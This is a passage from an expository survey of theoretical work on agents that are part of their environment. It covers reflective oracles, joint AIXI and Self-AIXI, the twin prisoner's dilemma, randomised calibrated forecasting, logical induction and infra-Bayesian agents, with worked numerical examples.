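The class satisfies all of Nachbar's conditions except purity, the requirement that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that purity fails using a strategy based on a numbered list of the machines. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle on whether machine t is more likely to play 1 than 0 in the current situation, then plays the opposite of the answer.

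If machine number t is deterministic, the contrary strategy is certain to move differently in round t. So no deterministic strategy in the class can make only moves that the contrary strategy might make. The contrary strategy is itself a machine with the oracle, so it also has a number on the list. In the round with that number, it has to play the opposite of itself, so it must toss a fair coin, like the self-contradicting machine. A version that replaced every such toss with a fixed choice would be deterministic and would make only moves that the contrary strategy might make, so it lies outside the class.

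Foster and Young's result depends on payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow payoffs to be perturbed this way, because with probability 1 no program can compute the result. They also argue that the proof would fail in their setting, because it relies on forecasts almost never landing on the exact value that makes a player indifferent. But ζ includes machines that may not halt, and the oracle's freedom in completing them is enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

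Suppose the matcher's payoff for two heads is 1.003 instead of 1, and both players care only about the current round. If they stopped being indifferent, both would play deterministic strategies from the class. They would learn to predict each other, and one of them would lose every round despite foreseeing each loss, which a player choosing best replies would never do. The forecasts must therefore stay at exactly 2/4.003. The argument works for any computable payoff, even one specified to fifty decimal places. Foster and Young's result still applies to uncomputable payoffs.

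### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof gave no way to calculate an oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to a reflective oracle, which shows that at least one is limit-computable.

The search numbers all possible queries. At stage k it assigns answers to the first k of them, using probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k), and runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check for violations of the rule. Stage 10, for example, covers ten queries, with probabilities in steps of 1/1024. If the answers pass, the search refines them slightly and adds another query. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and by the existence theorem some infinite sequence of refinements passes every check. The answers at each stage therefore eventually stop changing, but the search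 never signals when this has happened.

With this oracle, the strategies that converge to equilibrium in unknown games are also limit-computable, and so is reflective AIXI. The approximation for reflective AIXI is an anytime algorithm, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* counts as a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI without a margin of error. But the algorithm comes with no bound on the time needed. An ordinary program produces the provisional answers at every stage, so a rival with more time could calculate them first and exploit them. Sterkenburg's doubt about guarantees that hold only in the limit also applies here.

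A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could calculate the probability of the oracle's answer to a query about that machine, instead of making the query, and then deterministically do the opposite, so no answer would be consistent.

For the same reason, a halting oracle in the environment still threatens reasoners that share this reflective oracle. A hostile source could use it to calculate their forecasts and defeat them, just as it could defeat Solomonoff's predictor. The repair works for equally powerful reasoners that share the oracle, but a theorist must still assume that the environment contains nothing more powerful.

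### Sharing one oracle

The construction requires all the players to use the same oracle. For example, if one driver's oracle favours the left and the other's favours the right, each makes a choice that would be correct if both used that driver's oracle, and they collide. In a repeated game, a strategy that uses a different oracle may lie outside the class of strategies that a player's prior covers, in which case the prior has no grain of truth. Any strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle covers them all, because each makes only countably many strategies computable.

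In a one-round game, the shared oracle serves much the same purpose as the traditional assumption that all players expect the same equilibrium. It explains how players can reason about each other without an infinite regress, but not why they settle on keeping left. The learning results explain more because the players start without knowing each other's strategies, though the oracle still influences which equilibrium they reach.

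Wyeth and colleagues concede that the shared oracle is hard to justify as a model of people. They suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind, and that one agent can sensibly use the same oracle to model itself and its surroundings. They also note that the environment doesn't have to use the oracle. The convergence results should hold as long as the true environment belongs to the class, which includes every computable environment.

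Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a different objection in *Embedded Agency*, an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Agents with a reflective oracle still need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does, and therefore know all the consequences of their beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but consider the idealisation useful because it keeps AIXI's unlimited computing power and changes only whether the agent is part of its environment. This makes it possible to study the effects of being part of the environment separately from those of limited computing power.

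## When the reasoner must predict itself

AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action, but not which action it will take. This lets a theorist place AIXI outside its environment and assume that nothing inside it has comparable computing power.

The assumption fails once the reasoner's own actions count as part of the world, because the process that produces the history then includes a comparable hypercomputer, the reasoner itself. A theorist who excludes a second AIXI from the environment still can't exclude the reasoner from its own history. The theorist also can't fix the true hypothesis before choosing a reasoner to learn it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true hypothesis now describes the reasoner's behaviour too, so a different prior may lead to different behaviour and therefore to a different true hypothesis.

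### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to include the agent's actions in what is predicted is to treat the history as one sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and let the ordinary Solomonoff mixture predict the whole sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter note that theorists usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They study joint AIXI, an agent that plans its actions using this mixture's predictions of the percepts.

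In Joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's own action changes the hypotheses' weights. Suppose there are two equally weighted hypotheses. In the first, a lamp in the next room is on and the agent presses a button with probability 90%. In the second, the lamp is off and the agent presses the button with probability 10%. Pressing the button does not affect the lamp in either case. AIXI's hypotheses do not predict its actions, so after pressing the button it still assigns a 50% probability to the lamp being on. Joint AIXI assigns 90%, so if it receives a reward when the lamp is on, it presses the button. It follows the evidential formula for choice, with the unknown hypothesis as the hidden state.

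Joint AIXI's rule for choosing actions lies outside its hypothesis class. The mixture belongs to the class, but the agent takes the action with the highest expected value instead of drawing one from the mixture. As with AIXI, no program can compute that choice after every history. The learning problem is therefore not realizable, and the usual error bound is not guaranteed. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions to make the percept forecasts inaccurate.

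### Percepts that repeat the last action

The test case is a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as both percept and reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. If the rule takes a 50-bit program, AIXI's mixture loses at most 50 bits predicting the percepts, for any sequence of actions.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result about copied digits implies that the joint predictor can fail even when each percept copies the action before it. The actions correspond to the odd-numbered digits and the percepts to their copies. For some sequence of actions, the joint predictor infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below a fixed number less than 1, and its total loss on the percepts grows without limit.

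Adding up the losses shows how the usual guarantee fails. The class contains a hypothesis in which the actions are coin tosses and the percepts copy them. Suppose its program is 60 bits long. Over t rounds it loses t bits, all of them on the actions, so the mixture loses at most t + 60 bits in total. But this bound covers actions and percepts together, so if the mixture predicts the actions a little better than chance and loses only t − 1,000 bits on them, the bound allows it to lose 1,060 bits on the percepts.

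An adversary needs an uncomputable sequence of actions to exploit this. If a program could generate the actions, a program could also generate the whole history, and the mixture would learn it. Real coin tosses would not help the adversary either, because the coin-tossing hypothesis would then be true.

The failure disappears if we rescale the forecasts to add up to one. The ordinary mixture gives some probability to the history stopping, because some programs print a few digits and then nothing more. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.006 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.394 to no percept. Dividing the first two by their sum raises the forecast for the correct percept to 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic, never-ending environment in AIXI's class, the rescaled forecast of the correct percept tends to 1, whatever the actions. In the copying environment,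 the ordinary predictor therefore never persistently expects the wrong digit, and it gives the missing probability to the history stopping, which never happens.

The proof requires a program that can compute the next percept from the history, so the environment must be deterministic. If the percept copied the action only 90% of the time, the theorem would not apply. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably does not extend to such cases, but leave the question open. The theorem also does not bound how long learning takes, whereas AIXI's total loss on its percepts has a finite bound.

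Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions. In the copying environment, choosing 1 always earns the reward. If the agent eventually chose 1 every time, its whole history would be computable and it would learn the rule. It fails to learn only if no program can reproduce its choices. We can't rule this out, because its policy is uncomputable, but an uncomputable policy may still produce a very regular history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

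They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem. It uses only the part of each joint hypothesis that predicts percepts, and updates the weights only on how well these parts predict. On any sequence of actions, this mixture loses at most a constant number of bits more than AIXI's mixture, so it learns the copying rule. But the agent's actions no longer change the weights, and in the lamp example pressing the button would reveal nothing.

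### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different agent in 2023, called Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. One mixture, ξ, covers possible environments and updates on percepts. A second mixture, ζ, covers the policies that the agent might be following and updates on its own past actions. With γ as the weight on later rewards, Self-AIXI chooses

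the action a that maximises E[ next reward + γ × value of following ζ from then on ]

Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead and relies on ζ to predict the rest of its behaviour. Each choice improves on the behaviour ζ predicts. As ζ's predictions come to include these improvements, looking one step ahead amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain conditions.

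One condition is that the agent's actual policy belongs to the class that ζ covers. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent's own policy instead of an opponent's. Catt and colleagues assumed the condition without constructing a class that meets it.

A reflective oracle provides such a class. A machine with the oracle can compute Self-AIXI's choices, just as it can compute a best reply in a game. ζ therefore covers Self-AIXI and gives its policy a positive weight. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. reached this solution at about the same time.

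Another condition concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose door A gives a reward of 1. Door B gives nothing itself but leads to a room with a button that gives 1.5. The agent has never entered the room, and ζ assigns a 50% chance to it pressing the button. The agent therefore expects only 0.75 from door B and takes door A every day. If it were in the room, it would certainly press the button, since not pressing gives nothing. But because it never goes in, it may never correct its estimate of what it would do there.

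Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring that unusual actions not make the agent's self-forecasts much worse. They conjectured that every reasonable hypothesis class would meet this requirement, apart from some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the Solomonoff prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never converges to the best policy under its own beliefs. The agent still has a grain of truth, so accurate predictions of its actual behaviour are not enough for convergence. The agent does converge if the number of planning steps grows without limit. In the example with the doors, planning two steps ahead is enough, because the agent then works out what it would do in the room.

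Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning about its own behaviour gives it no information about the world. It also has a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe's rules determine what happens to those bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every difficulty of being part of the world, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. A theorist can prove that AIXI learns because AIXI always updates and plans in a specified way, but can't assume this of bits that may change at any moment.

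### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues keep joint AIXI's single mixture but enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. Each hypothesis λ, which they call a universe, gives a probability for every action and every percept, so it covers the agent, the environment and any other agents. The mixture ρ averages these universes, and its forecasts of the agent's actions serve as a self-model. The agent uses ρ's forecasts of the percepts given each action to choose the policy with the highest expected reward. This requires ρ to give every action a positive probability, even actions the agent will never take.

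If the class contains the true universe, ρ's forecasts of both actions and percepts converge to the truth. The copying environment is then harmless, because the agent's actions come from a process that the class includes.

A shared reflective oracle provides one such class. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over machines that can query an oracle about whether the mixture itself gives the next binary digit a probability above p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when the probability equals p exactly. They prove that such mixtures exist, but not that each prior has only one.

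| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each query | any machine that uses the oracle | the shared mixture |
| Probability that a machine prints nothing more | the oracle divides it between 0 and 1 | the mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | agents may have different ones | all agents have the same one |
| Queries per digit | no limit | a limit that the machine sets beforehand |
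| Planning | over an endless future | a finite number of steps, which may grow |

The inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's original mixture because it does not reassign the missing probability, but the theorist must accept a common prior and approximate planning. Both constructions require all the agents to share an oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a kind of "precomputed consistency".

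Unless its prior treats its policy and its environment as dependent, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that stands outside its environment.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The best-known case of such a link is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as before, so a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

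An agent that is certain it faces a copy, and knows that copies choose alike, only has to compare mutual cooperation, which yields 2, with mutual defection, which yields 1. It therefore cooperates. Programs called FairBots also cooperate with one another, but they must first read each other's source code.

Meulemans and colleagues show how agents can reach the same result without knowing in advance that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

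Let β be the current probability that the other player is a copy. If the other is a copy, cooperating pays 1 more than defecting. If the other is independent, cooperating pays 1 less, whatever the other does. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

β × 1 − (1 − β) × 1 = 2β − 1

so the agent cooperates when β is above one half.

Suppose α is 10% and an independent player defects in all of the first k rounds with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2)^k, which means 5% of independent players defect forever. A copy always makes the same move as the agent, so each matching round raises β.

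| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Expected gain from cooperating | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | defect |
| 2 | 17% | −0.65 | defect |
| 3 | 28% | −0.44 | defect |
| 4 | 40% | −0.21 | defect |
| 5 | 50.4% | +0.01 | cooperate |

The two reasoners cooperate in every later round too, because their moves keep matching. If α were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever, because even after endless mutual defection each would think the other more likely to be one of the 5% who always defect than a copy of itself.

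### Why a Solomonoff prior links agents to their worlds

The result depends on α, so we need a reason to give it a particular value. Meulemans and colleagues look for one in program length. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe with two unrelated agents of this length takes about 2,000 bits to specify, but one with two copies might take only 1,020, because the second agent needs just an instruction to use the same program again. They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by comparing the prior weight of the pair with the product of their separate weights:

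similarity = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

For a Solomonoff prior, the similarity is roughly the number of bits we save by describing the policy and environment together, which is about 980 in this example. If the prior treated them as independent, the similarity would always be zero.

Under any Solomonoff prior, the similarity between a policy and an environment is provably unbounded: for any number we choose, some pairs have a similarity above it. This holds for every universal machine and for any oracle the machines use, if they use one. Under such a prior, the agent's policy is therefore always informative about its environment. The proof builds policies and environments around the same function, so that we can recover the function from the behaviour of either. A more general version covers other shared subroutines that we can recover in this way.

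The theorem does not guarantee that α is large. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that it should be, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. But this compares the copy with only one particular different agent. A great many different agents are possible, and together they may have far more weight than the copy.

In the repeated game, α depends on how many more bits it takes to specify "the same program again" than "a new program follows". With 4 extra bits, the odds against a copy are about 16 to 1 and α is about 6%, so the players in the example eventually cooperate. With 5, α is about 3% and they never do. A different universal machine can change the count by more than one bit, so simplicity alone does not determine whether the players cooperate.

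Linking policies to environments does not always improve predictions either. A prior that links them can produce exactly the same mixture as one that treats them as independent. The linked prior's total loss, averaged over universes according to that prior, is never greater than the independent prior's, but the independent prior may do better in the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues argue that real agents are often similar, for example when they share genes or when developers build several AI systems from the same base model.

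### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player treats the other's strategy as fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium without this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its action reveals about the others. These beliefs must match what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, all the players also know the same distribution over possible universes and use it to judge actions that nobody takes. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for some choice of this distribution, so mutual defection is still possible.

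In a repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves, players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same mixture, they approach an embedded equilibrium.

Both definitions must specify what would follow from an action that the player is certain not to take. Suppose both twins always cooperate. To find the value of defecting, Meulemans and colleagues give mutual defection a small probability ε and mutual cooperation 1 − ε, then let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, a player who defects expects its twin to defect, so defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2. But we could instead give the small probability to the two outcomes in which only one player defects, which would fit everything the players observe equally well. A player who defects would then expect the other to cooperate, so defecting would yield 3 and cooperation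 would no longer be an equilibrium.

The difficulty is greater when the players don't know the rules of the game. Any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because each player may expect a terrible reward if it does anything else. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also become trapped by believing that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It then never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. Thompson sampling helps ordinary agents escape such traps, but Meulemans and colleagues leave extending it to these agents for future work.

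### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would defect against the twin, because the twin's move does not depend causally on the agent's, even if both follow from the same program. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating gives an expected payoff of 2q and defecting gives 1 + 2q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever q is, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem always adds $1,000. On this view, cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate, but it does not improve the outcome.

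Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, because the theory treats an action as an intervention that breaks the link between the action and its usual causes. When the agent is part of the universe, its deliberation is one of the events in that universe, and nothing intervenes from outside. The agent then forecasts less accurately if it ignores what its action reveals.

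This reply supports using the action as evidence in forecasts, but the causal theorist can accept that and still deny that the forecasts should guide the choice. A bystander who sees one twin cooperate should expect the other to cooperate too. The dispute is over whether the twin who is choosing should count this correlation as a reason to cooperate.

Another example from Meulemans and colleagues gives the causal theorist some support. An ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate in the repeated game if its class of environments includes one that copies its current move. It then makes the same forecasts and choices as the agent that believes in a twin, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. A causal theorist can say that both agents act as if they controlled the other player, although only the ordinary agent believes that it does.

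The payoffs are the strongest evidence on the other side. Two agents that reason evidentially earn 2 each per round once they start to cooperate, while two that reason causally earn 1 each. The causal theorist can answer that each cooperating twin could have earned 3 by defecting alone, but two exact copies never produce that outcome. An impostor might earn 3 by matching the agent's moves for several rounds and then defecting. In the model above, the agent gets 0 in that round instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. The mismatch proves that the other player is not a copy, so the agent defects from then on.

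## Guarantees that do not need the assumption

A shared reflective oracle lets equally powerful reasoners hold correct beliefs about one another, but only if they all use it and nothing more powerful exists. Despite the progress with such oracles, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider it an open problem to find a natural class of strategies that contains its own learners. A theorist can instead place no limit on the environment's power and require less of the reasoner.

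One such guarantee requires only that the reasoner do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. The bound on Solomonoff's loss for arbitrary sequences has this form. This kind of guarantee is much harder to obtain when the reasoner's actions affect what happens next. Kosoy and Pathak report that it then usually requires an impractically large amount of data, and that only very simple problems are known to need a manageable amount. The approaches below therefore provide other guarantees.

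### Forecasts chosen by a hidden coin

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1998 paper that a forecaster who randomises can escape Oakes's impossibility result. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version.

Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker, who chooses each day's weather. The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and remembers every past forecast, but has to choose today's weather without seeing today's forecast. To score the forecaster, we group the days by forecast, compare each forecast with the frequency of rain in its group, and average the differences over all days.

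A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce the probability of rain that it implies, rounded to the nearest value on a list. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, some reply gives a low score. It doesn't follow in general that one reply works against every strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it does follow in finite games where the players may randomise. Without randomising it can fail, as in matching pennies, where every fixed choice has a reply that beats it.

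Hart shows that, with N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected score down to 1/N. Reducing the average error to 10% therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to 1% takes at most a million. The proof doesn't depend on the rainmaker's computing power, so the bound holds even if the rainmaker has a hypercomputer.

The minimax proof shows that a suitable method exists without constructing one. In 1999, Foster published an explicit method that randomises between two neighbouring forecasts. We can see how such a method works on the source that prints 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

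Suppose the possible forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of 1s that followed that forecast minus the number expected from it. Suppose the 40% forecast has a gap of +6, so it has been too low, and the 50% forecast has a gap of −3, so it has been too high. The forecaster picks between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps, so it announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

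The squares of these two gaps add up to 45, and the forecaster wants to keep that total low.

| What the source does | Expected total afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prints 1 before the coin lands | 45.69 |
| Prints 0 before the coin lands | 45.62 |
| Sees the forecast, then contradicts it | 49.69 |

A source that can't see the coin does almost the same small amount of damage whichever digit it prints, because it loses nearly as much on one forecast as it gains on the other. The difference shrinks as the forecasts get closer together. A suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists unless some forecast has no gap at all, because the gap is never negative at 0% and never positive at 100%.

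If the result of the coin flip leaks to the source before it produces the next outcome, the source can contradict every forecast. It can follow each 40% forecast with a 1 and each 50% forecast with a 0, so the old impossibility result applies again.

If the environment may be able to predict a forecaster's coin flips, the forecaster can settle for a more lenient test. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes that deterministic forecasters can pass smooth tests, which do not separate forecasts that are almost equal. It also proposes announcing two nearby forecasts at once and letting the judge use the better one, which makes the coin unnecessary. For smooth tests, *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves that a forecaster can keep the total error over T steps to the order of √T against any adversary, so the average error after a million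 steps is around one part in a thousand, times a constant. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves a matching lower bound on the error that any forecaster can guarantee, even one that randomises.

Calibration is also a weak guarantee. Someone who forecasts 50% every time is calibrated on the sequence 010101…, despite missing the pattern. Hart notes that the minimax method can yield a stronger result, in which the forecaster's average squared error is also lower than any given rival's by the amount of that rival's miscalibration.

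Randomised forecasting thus replaces a limit on the environment's computing power with a limit on what the environment can observe. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant argues that this is also a substantial assumption, because giving an agent private random bits and assuming that nothing else in the world responds to them already separates part of the agent from its environment.

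### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A comparable rival makes other tasks difficult besides forecasting digits. A reasoner may also need to estimate the output of a long computation before it has time to run it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If a mathematical statement is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of the statement as of "1 + 1 = 2".

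*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 30% anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems.

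The program is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. "Polynomial time" means that the time needed to compute each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

Suppose the inductor kept pricing statements of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. If about a tenth of them are true, a trader who sold one share in each would make an average of 5 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

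To set its prices, the inductor relies on each trader's orders varying continuously with the price. For a single share, if the traders as a group would buy at low prices and sell at high ones, their orders cancel at some price in between. If they would buy at every price, the inductor can charge $1, a price at which no buyer can gain. The inductor also ignores a trader's orders once that trader might lose more than its budget.

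For each day, there is a statement that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 80 cents. At 70 cents the statement is true, so a buyer gains 30 cents. At 90 cents it is false, so a seller gains 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these statements tend to 80 cents.

No price is safe from every conceivable trader, because χ is true if its price is below 80 cents and false otherwise. A trader who bought below 80 cents and sold at any other price would profit every day, but the continuity rule forbids orders that jump from buying to selling at 80 cents. A permitted trader must reduce its orders smoothly to zero near the threshold, and the inductor can keep the price so close to 80 cents that the trader can't exploit which side the price is on. Each new χ therefore looks to permitted traders like a coin with an 80% chance of landing on "true", and a trader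 who bought a share every day would make unlimited profits only if the statements kept coming true more than 80% of the time.

If the threshold is 50 cents, χ describes the contrary source, which prints 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half. The inductor's forecast then approaches one half, and its loss approaches one bit per digit. Continuity serves the same purpose here as randomising does for a reflective oracle.

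The inductor's own algorithm is too slow to count as efficient, so the criterion gives no protection against a trader with as much computing power as the inductor. Logical induction therefore keeps a version of the old ranking, although everything in it is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that the algorithm wastes resources and does not choose actions, and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

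### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that have to act. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they argue that a learner whose world contains itself and more complex agents cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe that world exactly. It may still learn and use some property of the world, such as "every other digit is a 0".

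An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore the set of all probability distributions that fit some law. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. It judges each action by the lowest expected reward under any of them, and chooses the action for which this value is highest.

Suppose an agent can bet $1 at even odds on the next digit from a source, or decline. Its hypothesis is that the chance of a 1 is always at least 60%.

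| Choice | Worst case allowed by the hypothesis | Expected gain in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 1 | 60% chance of a 1 | $0.20 |
| Bet on 0 | 100% chance of a 1 | −$1.00 |
| Decline | any | $0 |

The agent bets on 1 and gains at least 20 cents a round on average. The source may use a halting oracle to vary the chance of a 1 between 60% and 100%, or it may calculate the agent's next bet and respond to it. No program could then describe the source, but the hypothesis still covers it because the source obeys the law. If the law allowed any chance from 0% to 100%, the agent would decline to bet.

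The agent can also learn which law holds. It might start with a prior over two hypotheses, "at least 60%" and "at most 40%", and shift weight between them as digits arrive. It assumes the worst only about what each law leaves unspecified.

Kosoy and Pathak measure this learning in a repeated choice among options, which they call a robust bandit. In each round the learner picks an option x, and an adversary picks any distribution P that the true law h* allows for x. Let V* be the best reward per round that someone who knew the law could guarantee:

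V* = max over x of [ min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward ]

regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

In the betting example, V* is $0.20. An agent with regret of √T dollars would average at least $0.19 over 10,000 rounds, even if it didn't know at the start which of the two laws was true. This guarantee is possible because regret is measured against V* and ignores how much more the agent could have earned by foreseeing the adversary's choices.

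*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how the approach protects an agent from a better predictor. Omega, the predictor, has two yes-or-no questions and will ask one of them. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and thinks the questions are independent. He wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he is right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

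Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. For any answers she might give, her set of probability distributions includes one under which betting loses money, so she declines to bet. Bob could also avoid the loss if he assigned a high probability to Omega's choice depending on his answers, but he would have to think of that possibility first.

### Updating, and predictors of the agent

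A set of distributions is not quite enough, because an agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon its own best plan. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and must then say "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the face it sees and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It should say "tails" when it sees tails, which leaves the question of what to say when it sees heads.

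| Reply to heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the plan to say "tails" is better. Once the agent sees heads, however, each reply would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two replies look equally good. The agent can stick to the better plan only if it remembers what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses store this amount as a number attached to each distribution.

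The theory also covers predictors that respond to the agent's policy. For Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains one environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take one box and another in which it expects the agent to take both. Diffractor and Vanessa add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever contradicts the prediction, so the worst case is always an accurate prediction. The agent takes one box because the worst case is then $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both.

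Critics call this rule artificial because it builds in the assumption that the predictor is right and then derives the same thing as a conclusion. Later versions avoid the infinite reward by giving contradictory cases no weight, which is tidier but makes the same assumption. The more useful claim is that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to reach the best reward in many repeated games of this kind, whereas ordinary learning agents can fail to reach it. The infra-Bayesian agent still has difficulty when the prediction depends on what it would do after an observation that never occurs.

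Unlike the randomised forecaster, the agent does not need a hidden source of randomness. Diffractor and Vanessa let it request random digits from a device that is part of the environment. The agent's hypotheses can allow for the device being biased, readable by others or absent.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In one test, it chose between two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step. It knew only that the first arm's chance lay between 30% and 70% and the second's between 40% and 80%. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with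 a uniform prior over these ranges would make the same choice.

A second test shows the drawback more clearly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table gives the median regret of the agents that always take the action they currently rate highest.

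| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian with the correct prior | Bayesian who expects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The cautious agent had much less regret than the Bayesian when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, but no less when the prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, it had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian. A theorist with good grounds for a prior should therefore use it. The tests involved only small problems in which actions do not change the state of the world, and the cautious agent's regret kept growing in proportion to time.

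Some critics doubt that worst cases should guide choice, since almost any action could end in disaster. Defenders answer that a hypothesis can limit how likely disaster is, and that the agent learns such limits from experience. This reply is fair, but the agent still needs a true hypothesis. A hypothesis such as "the chance is at least 60%" is much easier to get right than a full description of the source, but the guarantee no longer holds if every hypothesis in the agent's class is false.

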